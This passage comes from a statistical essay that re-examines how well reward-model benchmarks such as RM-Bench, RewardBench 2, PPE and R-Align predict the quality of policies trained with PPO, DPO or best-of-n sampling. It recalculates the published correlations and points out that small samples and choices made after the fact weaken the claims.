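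Numbers 1 to 9 are same-lineage reward models, which come from the same model family as the policy (Malik and colleagues call them "on-policy"). These models' RewardBench 2 scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, yet all nine policies trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Training the same starting policy with DPO on the Tulu pairs gives about the same result (60.3). Malik and colleagues say that PPO results "saturate" once a reward model is decent, and they note that Ivison and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2024.

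The order within this group probably means very little. The paper lists the same starting model, pairs, learning rate and number of passes through the data for numbers 4 and 7, but their policies differ by 0.8 points, two-thirds of the spread among the nine. The listed settings for numbers 13 and 14 also match each other, and their policies differ by 1.3 points. To rank the nine policies, a benchmark would have to predict differences no larger than those between repeat runs.

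The five remaining reward models do not follow this pattern. Numbers 13 to 15 started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That model and the Tulu models both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Number 15 is the cleanest comparison with number 4 because the two share training pairs, learning rate and number of passes. Number 15 scores higher on RewardBench 2 (69.5 against 60.0), on RM-Bench (70.4 against 66.9) and in best-of-n sampling (54.7 against 53.6), but the policy trained with it using PPO scores 56.4, against 59.5 for the policy trained with number 4. Number 13 has the highest RewardBench 2 score, but two days of training with it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points.

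Numbers 16 and 17 have the right lineage, but they were trained only on the Skywork pairs, whose prompts differ from those the policy saw during PPO. Their policies reached 57.0 and 58.5, below the plateau but closer to it than the Llama-based ones. Malik and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the mismatch in prompts. They may be right, but the Skywork collection is also less than a third the size of the Tulu one, and the Tulu collection includes answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT itself, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the prompts. Combining the two collections did no harm in numbers 1 to 3.

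Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for the Llama-based reward models with a weaker KL penalty (β = 0.0325 instead of 0.05) and found the same gap. But these results all come from one policy of one size, and the only other lineage tested is closely related.

*RewardBench 2* recommends that developers copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from a model in their own policy's family, instead of downloading the reward model itself. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, gives the same advice in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, and adds that for best-of-n sampling developers can pick the top scorer in their domain. The table supports the advice about lineage well. It gives much less support for copying high-scoring recipes, because the recipes behind numbers 1 to 9 gave the same result even though their scores on RewardBench 2 differ by almost 19 points.

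### The retest of RM-Bench

Malik and colleagues reported the RM-Bench scores to show that the lineage problem is not limited to their own benchmark. They describe the pattern but give no correlation coefficients for RM-Bench, so the coefficients in the next table were calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | With PPO, all 17 | With PPO, 14 without flipped labels | With PPO, 9 same-lineage (nos. 1–9) | With best-of-n, 14 without flipped labels |
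|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 | −0.32 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.10 | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.26 | 0.65 |

RM-Bench's correlation with PPO results in the first column, 0.85, is higher than its rivals', but nearly all of it comes from one reward model, number 12. That model scores 31 points below the average on RM-Bench, and its policy scores 19 points below the average after PPO. It contributes 86% of the sum of products from which r is calculated. Removing it lowers r to 0.35, removing number 11 as well lowers it to −0.06, and removing all three flipped-label models lowers it to −0.72.

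The three sabotaged models are a useful control, since a benchmark that couldn't detect them would be worthless. But a developer choosing a reward model wouldn't be considering models with reversed training labels, so the correlation across all 17 models doesn't show how well the benchmark would guide that choice.

The −0.72 coefficient mostly reflects lineage, so it does not mean that a better RM-Bench score makes for a worse policy. The three Llama-based reward models have the three highest RM-Bench scores of the 17 and the three lowest PPO results of the 14 that have them. Still, a developer who ignored lineage and picked the top scorer on RM-Bench would get a much weaker policy. That model, number 14, produced a policy that gained 1.7 points, while number 8, which has the lowest RM-Bench score of the 14 with PPO results, produced the best policy, with a gain of 6.6.

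Comparing only the nine same-lineage reward models removes that effect and gives a correlation of −0.32, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to 0.44. This isn't evidence of a negative relationship or of no relationship, because the scores vary too little: the nine RM-Bench scores span only 3.2 points and the policies' scores 1.2.

This also suggests a way to reconcile the retest with the 0.55 that Liu and colleagues reported. Their four reward models average between 52.2% and 60.1% on RM-Bench, well below the 65.9% where the plateau in the table begins. Up to the plateau, gains from PPO do rise with RM-Bench accuracy, from none for reward model 11 (50.7%) to 2.3 points for reward model 10 (56.4%) and about 6 points on the plateau. Both experiments could be right if RM-Bench helps identify weak reward models but is of little help in choosing among decent ones. However, Liu and colleagues used a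 different policy and a different mix of accuracies, and the rise in Malik and colleagues' data depends on a few deliberately spoiled models.

In the retest, without the flipped-label models, RM-Bench has a correlation of 0.81 with the best-of-n average, compared with 0.65 for RewardBench 2 and 0.43 for RewardBench. That leaves only 14 reward models, several of them near-copies of one another, so the order of the three benchmarks could easily change in a new sample. Including the three flipped-label models inflates the best-of-n correlations too, raising RewardBench 2's to 0.91. Some of the 0.87 correlation across 113 reward models may therefore also come from a long tail of bad ones.

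No benchmark could have done well at both tasks in this sample, because the two sets of downstream results disagree with each other. Across the 14 reward models, best-of-n results and PPO results correlate at −0.54. When two quantities are related like that, a benchmark that tracks one of them is limited in how well it can track the other:

$$r_{\text{bench, PPO}} \le r_{\text{bench, BoN}}\, r_{\text{BoN, PPO}} + \sqrt{\left(1 - r_{\text{bench, BoN}}^2\right)\left(1 - r_{\text{BoN, PPO}}^2\right)}$$

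Given RM-Bench's correlation of 0.81 with best-of-n results, its correlation with PPO results can be at most about 0.07. Better answer pairs would not have raised that limit. Raising it would require a score that takes the policy into account, which benchmark accuracy does not.

### Overall score, hard accuracy and the choice of checkpoint

The RM-Bench column almost certainly holds the overall score, although Malik and colleagues do not say which score it is. Their ordinary reward models score between 66% and 71%. In Liu and colleagues' results, comparable reward models with 8 billion parameters have overall scores of 67% to 70%, but hard accuracies of only 43% to 53%.

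The retest concerns the overall RM-Bench score, and hard accuracy makes up only a third of that score. Models with similar overall scores can differ widely in hard accuracy. Liu and colleagues list a reward model built on Qwen2 7B with an overall score of 64.9% and a hard accuracy of 34.5%, while SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct has an overall score of 64.8% and a hard accuracy of 69.4%. If the 14 ordinary reward models differ that much in their resistance to style, hard accuracy could relate to their PPO results quite differently from the overall score. The published table isn't enough to determine whether it does. The retest does count against the broader wording in Liu and colleagues' abstract.

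The PPO results may hide some of the damage caused by style bias. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved partway through training, across several training settings. Suppose one reward model raises its policy's score to 60 and keeps it there, while another raises the score to 60 but then lets it fall to 52 as the policy learns to pad its answers. The table would list both as 60. A style-biased reward model is a plausible cause of that kind of late decline, which a style-controlled benchmark is supposed to predict. Some damage is still visible, since even the best checkpoint from reward model 12 scored far below the starting policy.

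Reporting the best checkpoint is defensible if developers also monitor training and stop at the peak. It is less informative for developers who train for a fixed number of steps, and part of the plateau may depend on this reporting choice.

### Similar results from other training set-ups

Later experiments with other models support the same conclusion, which would otherwise rest on one policy and one laboratory's reward models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) picked 13 reward models that covered a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They used each one to train four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with three runs per combination, using RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute. For each policy, they ranked the reward models by accuracy and by how much they improved the policy, then compared the two rankings with the Spearman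 correlation (Pearson's r computed on ranks). The correlation stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy they tried, and in some settings it was negative.

Shang and colleagues' set-up ought to have helped accuracy predict policy quality. They measured accuracy mainly on answers to the same prompts that the policies trained on, which removes the mismatch between benchmark prompts and training prompts. They also used another reward model, ArmoRM, to judge both which answer in a pair was better and how much each policy had improved, so the two measurements used the same standard of quality. This standard depends on ArmoRM's judgement alone, but they report similar trends when a GPT model judged the policies instead, and when they took the accuracies from RewardBench 2.

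The pattern extends to generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *R-Align* (2026), ordinary accuracy on three benchmarks correlated with the quality of the trained policies at only 0.22 to 0.38. On one of them, HelpSteer3, all the reward models scored between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that gives almost as little basis for predicting policy quality as the nine same-lineage models did.

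## The view that other measurements predict policy quality better

If accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs predicts PPO results poorly, the cause may be the choice of pairs or the use of accuracy as the measure. Frick and colleagues changed the pairs, building their benchmark from human votes and from answers that a program can check. *R-Align* keeps the usual pairs but also checks whether the reward model picked the right answer for the right reason. Both papers report higher correlations with policy quality than the 0.55 that Liu and colleagues found for RM-Bench, but each used nine or fewer reward models.

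### Votes and answers that a program can mark

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, came out in the same month as RM-Bench. Half of it consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The votes compare 20 leading models and cover more than 121 languages. Human-preference accuracy is the share of these votes, excluding ties, for which the reward model scores the voter's chosen answer higher.

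The correctness half has 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, competition maths, graduate-level science, short Python programs and precise instructions. For each prompt, one language model wrote 32 answers. Correctness accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers a right answer to a wrong one from the same model. This is close to RM-Bench's normal accuracy in maths and code, but nobody rewrote the answers to even out their style. Frick and colleagues avoided planted errors, which RM-Bench uses in chat, because they don't look like the errors a policy makes during training.

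One weakness of the human-preference half is that a reward model can get much of its accuracy there by preferring longer answers, an effect that RM-Bench tries to remove. Frick and colleagues ran a baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel, which seems to do little more than prefer the longer answer, since it agrees with the voter on only 6% of the pairs in which the shorter answer won. It still agrees with voters on 59.8% of all pairs, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models they went on to test. On the correctness half, the same baseline gets 46%.

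### Nine policies in front of voters

All nine policies started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which wrote 16 candidate answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena. The answer each reward model ranked highest became the chosen answer, and one from a random place in its ranking became the rejected answer. After DPO training, the policies were compared in 12,190 blind votes. Frick and colleagues chose popular reward models with high RewardBench scores because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart.

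The table sets three of PPE's accuracies (%) beside the ratings that voters gave the policies.

| Reward model | Human-preference accuracy | Correctness accuracy | Accuracy where the shorter answer won | Policy's rating | Rating with style controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 69 | 55.8 | 1216 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 62 | 54.0 | 1209 | 1203 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 60 | 45.8 | 1204 | 1201 |
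| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 64 | 54.0 | 1200 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 61 | 56.8 | 1189 | 1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 61 | 54.7 | 1176 | 1171 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 56 | 54.5 | 1173 | 1170 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 63 | 52.4 | 1173 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 61 | 62.7 | 1172 | 1170 |
| None (starting policy) | | | | 1178 | 1177 |
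| Correlation with rating | 0.71 | 0.60 | −0.36 | | |
| Correlation with style-controlled rating | 0.66 | 0.58 | −0.37 | | |

Training improved five of the policies and left the other four roughly unchanged. The best gained 38 points, which on Chatbot Arena's scale means winning about 55% of its comparisons with the starting policy. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest overall RM-Bench score in Liu and colleagues' results, was the reward model for one of the four policies that did not improve. One reward model is weak evidence, but a developer who had chosen by RM-Bench score would have seen no improvement from this training run.

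### Which measurements predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues found that human-preference accuracy was the best single predictor, ahead of every correctness metric. The accuracies in the table show the same order, with r = 0.71 for human preference and 0.60 for correctness. Among the correctness tests, maths predicted the ratings best.

Measurements that combine a reward model's choices across many pairs predicted policy quality less well than accuracy on single pairs. PPE also uses each reward model's preferences to rank the 20 chatbots and compares that ranking with the voters' ranking. This agreement had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policy. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranks the chatbots most like the voters do (a Spearman correlation of 0.95), but it agrees with the voter on only 56.6% of individual pairs, the lowest share of the nine.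 DPO learns from individual pairs, so errors that cancel out across thousands of votes still harm the trained policy.

Frick and colleagues also scored each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average, which raised the correlation to a peak of 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where its reward model is weak. In their conclusion, they report a correlation of 0.77 for PPE as a whole.

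Those two figures are probably too high, because Frick and colleagues found the best measurement by trying many on the same nine policies. The human-preference half alone has 49 correlations, from seven metrics in seven categories. With nine reward models, a useless metric has about a 1 in 40 chance of correlating above 0.67. If 20 independent metrics were all useless, there would be a 40% chance that at least one correlated above 0.67. PPE's metrics overlap, so the true chance is lower, but a fair test would need new reward models.

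The single correlations are fragile too. The 95% interval for human-preference accuracy runs from 0.08 to 0.93. Much of the 0.71 comes from the two Athene reward models, which have the highest human-preference accuracies and the two best policies. Without them the correlation falls to 0.28, and the one for correctness accuracy falls to 0.29, so the order of the two predictors disappears. (Four of PPE's authors also helped to develop Athene. That doesn't make the votes wrong, since the voting was blind, but it is a reason to want a replication by someone else.)

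PPE benefits from a close match between the test and the outcome, because the benchmark's votes, most of the training prompts and the final judges all come from Chatbot Arena. This match is sensible if the aim is to please those voters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains why such a match should help in general. During training, a reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts, so its accuracy on other prompts and on answers from other sources can mislead. In addition to accuracy, that paper uses the variance of the reward model's scores. But because of the match, a high correlation here is little evidence of how well PPE would predict policy quality for a developer who trains on other prompts and cares about, say, correct code.

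### The negative result for RewardBench

Among the same reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the voters' ratings. Frick and colleagues' explanation is that the scores were once useful, but as reward models improved, the highest-scoring ones stopped producing the best policies.

Their selection of reward models could explain the negative correlation. All nine scored well on RewardBench, so their scores may vary too little to predict anything, as RM-Bench's did among the nine same-lineage models. With only nine models, a weak correlation can easily come out negative by chance. The result is good evidence that RewardBench can't rank strong reward models, but it does little to show that a higher score leads to a worse policy.

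The result was also obtained only with DPO. The reward models scored only answers that the starting policy had written, so no policy could drift towards answers that fooled its reward model, as it can in PPO. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model. They measured one of these by letting each reward model choose from more and more answers and recording how often its choice was right. When InternLM2-7B-Reward chose among answers by Claude 3 Haiku, its accuracy peaked at 57% and fell to 46% with 32 answers. This overoptimization might have ruined a policy trained with PPO, but the policy trained with DPO using this reward model came third.

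### Taking style out of the votes

Voters may like long and well-formatted answers, so the ratings could reflect the same bias that RM-Bench is meant to detect. In an appendix, Frick and colleagues recalculated the ratings with style controlled. Ordinary ratings come from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. The style-controlled version also accounts for the two answers' length and Markdown formatting, so that a policy's style doesn't raise its rating.

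The adjustment changed little. The top policy's lead over the starting policy shrank from 38 points to 32, and the top six policies kept their order. Frick and colleagues report slightly lower correlations for the human-preference metrics and no change for the correctness metrics. In the table, the correlation for human-preference accuracy drops from 0.71 to 0.66 and the correlation for correctness accuracy from 0.60 to 0.58, so the ranking of the predictors stays the same.

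If length and formatting explain only a small part of the differences between the nine policies, a benchmark that measures resistance to style can predict little of those differences. PPE includes a rough counterpart to hard accuracy, which is accuracy on the pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer. Its correlation with the policies' ratings is −0.36, with an interval from −0.82 to 0.40. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was the most accurate on those pairs but produced the lowest-rated policy, while InternLM2-7B-Reward was the least accurate and produced the third-best.

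It is an imperfect counterpart because it ignores formatting, and because nobody has checked that the longer answer contains an error when a voter picks the shorter one. The training method may also have hidden the effect of style. All 16 answers to a prompt came from one policy and probably looked alike, so even a strong length bias in the reward model would have had little effect.

### Checking the reason as well as the verdict

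*R-Align* observes that a generative reward model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In the paper's example, a user is upset about freezing during a presentation. One answer consoles the user and gives advice in a bulleted list, and the other lectures about the amygdala. The reward model correctly prefers the consoling answer, but its reason is that the bullet points make the answer easier to scan.

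RM-Bench would look for this weakness by moving the formatting to the worse answer and seeing whether the verdict changes. *R-Align* leaves the answers alone and reads the explanation. It uses three quantities:

- **Label accuracy** is the ordinary kind, the share of pairs with the right verdict.
- **Spurious correctness** is the share of those right verdicts whose stated reason does not match a reference explanation.
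- **The fidelity score** is the share of all pairs in which both the verdict and the reason are right.

It follows that

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{label accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written comments, the reward model RRM-32B has a label accuracy of 74.7%. However, 59.0% of its correct verdicts are spurious, so its fidelity score is only 30.6%. Qwen3-14B has almost the same accuracy (74.1%) but a fidelity score of 44.5%.

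Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each reward model's reasons matched them. On HelpSteer3 it summarized human judges' comments, and on the other benchmarks it was given the right verdict and justified it. The check against human judgement covers 53 pairs and one reward model, with an agreement (F1 score) of 0.90. More fundamentally, a reward model's written reasons may not be the ones that produced its verdict, so it could learn to write good explanations and still choose responses by length.

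### Seven policies, one of which collapsed

The test of the fidelity score used PPO with Qwen3-8B as the starting policy. For each training prompt, the reward model compared the policy's answer with a reference answer from another language model, and the policy earned +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An answer that was longer than the reference by more than a set limit, 40% to 60% depending on the reference, counted as a loss regardless of the reward model's judgment. This rule blocks the most obvious way for a policy to exploit a bias toward long answers, so here too a length-controlled benchmark had less to predict than in ordinary training.

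Policy quality is the average over eight tests of maths, science, coding, instruction following and chat. The starting policy averages 53.9.

| Reward model | Label accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Fidelity score on HelpSteer3 | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
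| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | about 54.8 |

The last figure is inferred, because *R-Align* does not list the average for RRM-32B's policy with the others. It does describe that policy's collapse, in which test results fell while reward kept rising. A value of 54.8 reproduces five of the six published correlations and gives 0.89 for the sixth instead of the published 0.92.

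On HelpSteer3, the published correlation with policy quality is much higher for the fidelity score (r = 0.947) than for label accuracy (r = 0.366), but both correlations come from only seven policies, one of which lies far from the rest. The next table gives the correlations on all three benchmarks (for PPE, on its human-preference pairs), with and without that policy.

| Predictor | Policies | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
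|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | All 7 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Label accuracy | 6, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity score | All 7 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Fidelity score | 6, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Label accuracy predicts poorly largely because of one reward model, RRM-32B. Without it, label accuracy predicts policy quality fairly well, and the fidelity score is still ahead on all three benchmarks but by much less. RRM-32B still matters, because a developer would badly want to know that a reward model ruins policies, and the fidelity score indicated this when label accuracy did not. But that is only one such success, and a correlation of 0.95 makes the relationship seem better established than it is.

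The other six are not independent either. They come from two starting models, and two of them have the highest fidelity scores because *R-Align*'s training method rewards a model only when its verdict and reason are both right, which is also the definition of the fidelity score. The policies trained with these two were the best of the seven. Better reasons may have made the policies better, or the training may have improved the reward models in some other way that also raised the score.

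The two reward models trained on verdicts alone are a better test of the fidelity score because they weren't trained to optimize it. On HelpSteer3, their fidelity scores and policy quality moved in opposite directions. Training on verdicts raised Qwen3-8B's fidelity score by 0.9 points while its policy got 0.5 points worse, and lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 4.4 points while its policy got 0.3 points better. Differences this small between policies may well be noise, which is a reason to doubt that any score could rank them.

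The best policy's average score was 7.8 points higher than the starting policy's. All of that gain came from the three chat tests, while its maths, science and coding results fell slightly. Language models grade the chat tests, and they may themselves be biased by style.

### Benchmarks for counselling and for personal taste

Two benchmarks from 2026 test reward models on narrower tasks and report a correlation with downstream performance. In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) study simulated cognitive behavioural therapy. The chosen answer in each pair is the counsellor's reply from the source case, and the rejected answer comes from a language model instructed to include a subtle therapeutic fault. They removed answers of extreme length so that reward models would gain less from favouring long replies.

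In Zhou and colleagues' best-of-n experiment, accuracy on the benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.700 with the quality of the selected replies (p = 0.036), against 0.633 for RewardBench 2 (p = 0.067). The p-values are consistent with a sample of nine reward models. Only the first correlation is significant at the 0.05 level, but the gap between the two is tiny. It could come from swapping two reward models in the accuracy ranking, if they were two places apart in both that ranking and the ranking by reply quality. Zhou and colleagues did not test PPO, and they judged quality with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close a text is in meaning to a reference.

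Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) study personal preference in *Personalized RewardBench*. As in most of RM-Bench, one language model writes both answers in a pair, but it writes one to fit a particular user's criteria and the other to avoid them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for accuracy and helpfulness. As intended, the large difference they found was in how well the answers fit the user.

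Ma and colleagues tested six reward models with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The Spearman correlation between accuracy on their benchmark and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations for two older sets of personal preferences were lower, at 0.14 or below. If the six reward models were in random order, a correlation of 0.37 or higher would occur about one time in four, so it is hard to accept Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the correlation is strong.

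Ma and colleagues anticipate the objection that six reward models are too few. They reply that they measured each one's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs, with narrow confidence intervals. But the correlation still rests on six points, and adding pairs doesn't reduce its uncertainty.

### RM-Bench beside the alternatives

| Study | Reward models | Use of the scores | Proposed measurement | Its correlation | Rival's correlation |
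|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 4 | PPO | RM-Bench accuracy | 0.55 | 0.21 (RewardBench) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | PPE | 0.77 | negative (RewardBench) |
| *R-Align* | 7 | PPO | Fidelity score | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.22 to 0.38 (label accuracy) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 9 | Best-of-n | PRMB accuracy | 0.70 (Spearman) | 0.63 (RewardBench 2) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Personalized RewardBench accuracy | 0.37 (Spearman) | 0.03 and 0.14 (older personal sets) |

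In every row, the measurement that the researchers proposed predicts policy quality better than the one they compared it with. Some of this advantage is surely real, since people design benchmarks to fix faults they have noticed. But researchers also choose the reward models, the downstream tests and the measurement to compare against, and a benchmark that predicted worse than the existing one would be hard to publish as an improvement. The correlations can't be compared across rows, because each comes from a different policy and a different definition of quality. A benchmark that predicts Chatbot Arena votes with a correlation of 0.77 might predict maths scores better or worse than RM-Bench does, and no row uses RM-Bench as the comparison.

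The 17-model PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues is the only one to compare RM-Bench and PPE on the same policies, and they report that PPE shares the lineage problem. Among their eight strongest same-lineage reward models, the correlation with PPO results is 0.34 for PPE's human-preference accuracy, −0.48 for its correctness accuracy and −0.29 for RM-Bench. None of these correlations is statistically significant, which with eight reward models would require a correlation above about 0.71 in either direction.

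## What a correlation across four reward models can show

The same arithmetic applies to the result behind RM-Bench's claim, a correlation of 0.55 with policy results, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Liu and colleagues report both correlations with p-values. All other correlations, intervals and sample sizes in this section are new calculations from published scores.

### Where the twelve points come from

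The standard test converts a correlation r across n points into

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and works out the p-value from t. With n = 12, a correlation of 0.21 gives t = 0.68 and p = 0.51, exactly as published. Eleven points would have given about 0.54 and thirteen 0.49. A correlation of 0.55 gives t = 2.08 and p = 0.064, and a value slightly below 0.55 gives the published 0.07. So the test treated four reward models in three domains as twelve separate observations.

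Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the four policies and published their scores in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, so the twelve points can be rebuilt. The table gives each policy's change from the starting policy, in per cent.

| Reward model's training data | Maths and reasoning tests | Code tests | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +1.7 | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +2.9 | +0.9 |
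| Nectar | +7.1 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | +2.9 | +2.9 | −13.5 |

Pairing these changes with the RM-Bench accuracies, standardized within each domain, gives r = 0.548 and p = 0.065, which round to the published values. (The scale of the published plot reaches higher than any gain in the table, so some detail may differ.)

Ten of the twelve changes lie between 0 and 2.9%. The other two contribute 95% of the sum of products used to calculate r: the collapse in safety of the Chatbot Arena policy (63%) and the gain in maths of the Nectar policy (32%). r falls to 0.50 without the first point, 0.44 without the second, and 0.20 without either. Ivison and colleagues also saw the safety collapse with DPO, and suggest Chatbot Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, the point that contributes most to the correlation reflects the volunteers' preferences about content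 as much as any preference for length or formatting.

### Intervals around the two correlations

The usual confidence interval for a correlation relies on a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which puts r on a scale where its sampling error hardly depends on the true value:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

The standard error of Fisher's z for twelve points is 1/3, so a 95% interval extends 0.65 to either side of z. RM-Bench's correlation of 0.55 becomes z = 0.62, with an interval from −0.03 to 1.27. Converted back, the interval for the true correlation is −0.03 to 0.85. The same calculation for RewardBench's correlation of 0.21 gives an interval from −0.41 to 0.70.

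Two correlations can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so it is better to test the difference directly. The gap is 0.41 on Fisher's scale. If the two correlations were independent, its standard error would be √(1/9 + 1/9) = 0.47, and the p-value would be 0.39. They are not independent, because both benchmarks are compared with the same policy results. If the benchmarks rank reward models similarly, the two correlations share much of their sampling error, which makes the gap easier to detect. Liu and colleagues don't report how closely the two sets of scores agree, but even if they correlated at 0.8, the p-value would be about 0.07. The data do not establish that RM-Bench predicts policy quality better than RewardBench.

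### Twelve points from four reward models

All of these figures assume twelve independent observations, but the twelve points come from only four reward models. Each reward model appears three times, always with the same policy from a single training run. If a preference dataset is poor, its reward model can be weak in every domain, and its three points then mostly repeat the same information. The Chatbot Arena reward model has the lowest hard accuracy of the four in maths, safety and code.

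In the worst case, the three domains are perfectly correlated and the effective sample size is four. With four independent points, the t-test simplifies to p = 1 − |r|, so a correlation of 0.55 has a p-value of 0.45, and r must exceed 0.95 for p to fall below 0.05. The 95% interval around 0.55 runs from −0.87 to 0.99. A rank correlation cannot reach p = 0.05 with four reward models. They can fall in 24 different orders, so even a perfect ranking has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.08.

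The worst case is too harsh, because the domains use different prompts and different tests. A fairer check keeps each reward model's three accuracies together and each policy's three results together, then computes the correlation for all 24 ways of matching reward models to policies. The true matching gives the highest correlation, and the next highest is 0.48. This counts in RM-Bench's favour. The one-sided p-value is 1/24, or 0.04, the lowest this test can give with four reward models. The two-sided evidence is weaker, because one wrong matching gives −0.54, almost as far from zero as the real result, and the common practice of doubling the one-sided p-value gives 0.08.

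### Choosing the accuracy domain by domain

That check takes as given the choice of normal accuracy for code and hard accuracy for maths and safety. We can calculate the results of the other choices from the policies' scores. Each of the first three rows uses only four data points.

| Domain | With easy accuracy | With normal accuracy | With hard accuracy | Used in RM-Bench's 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
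| Maths | −0.87 | −0.65 | 0.83 | Hard |
| Code | 1.00 | 0.74 | −0.99 | Normal |
| Safety | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.79 | Hard |
| All twelve points | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

On code, the reward models with higher hard accuracy produced worse policies, and the relationship was almost linear. This is weak evidence, because the four policies' code scores range only from 45.6 to 46.4, and repeat training runs can easily differ by that much. The same caution applies to the 0.74 that went into the published figure.

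Using hard accuracy in every domain lowers the overall correlation from 0.55 to 0.45 and raises the p-value to 0.14. Choosing hard or normal accuracy separately for each domain gives eight possible combinations, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.58. The published combination has the second highest correlation.

The p-value of 0.07 is valid only if the researchers would have made the same choice between hard and normal accuracy in each domain whatever the results. The reason Liu and colleagues give for their choice doesn't depend on the results, but they don't mention fixing it in advance. In the matching test, with the accuracies fixed as published, only the true matching reaches 0.548. If a researcher could pick hard or normal accuracy in each domain afterwards, three of the 24 matchings could reach it, and the one-sided p-value would rise from 0.04 to 0.125.

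In the bottom row, the correlation rises from 0.07 to 0.30 to 0.45 as style goes from favoring the right answer to favoring the wrong one. We would expect this order if style control helps, though with four reward models it could easily change. RM-Bench's overall score, the figure a developer is most likely to look up, correlates at only 0.28.

### How many reward models would be enough

Suppose the true correlations really were 0.55 and 0.21. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level, a study would need

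$$n = 3 + \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(0.618 - 0.213)^2} \approx 99$$

reward models. The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the denominator is the squared gap on Fisher's scale. The factor of 2 is there because both correlations carry sampling error.

This calculation treats the two correlations as independent, so it overstates the number of reward models needed if the benchmarks' scores are positively correlated. A study would need about 55 reward models if the scores correlated at 0.5, and about 24 if they correlated at 0.8. It would also need about 24 just to show that RM-Bench's correlation is above zero.

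Malik and colleagues used 768 GPU-hours for each PPO run. At that rate, one run for each of 99 reward models would take about 76,000 GPU-hours, and 24 reward models would take about 18,000.

### What the small, controlled sample gains

Still, the reward model is the only intended difference between the four policies, whereas larger samples usually mix starting models, sizes and algorithms, which can swamp the reward model's effect. In the 17-model experiment by Malik and colleagues, differences in the reward models' lineage were enough to make RM-Bench's correlation with PPO results negative once the deliberately spoiled models were excluded. A developer may learn more about cause and effect from four well-matched reward models than from forty assorted ones, even if the size of the effect remains almost unknown.

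The matching is looser than Liu and colleagues describe, though. Ivison and colleagues had only 20,465 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a third as many as from each of the other three collections, and the most influential point in the correlation comes from Chatbot Arena. Each policy also trained on prompts from the same collection as its reward model, so its result reflects the prompts as well as the reward model.

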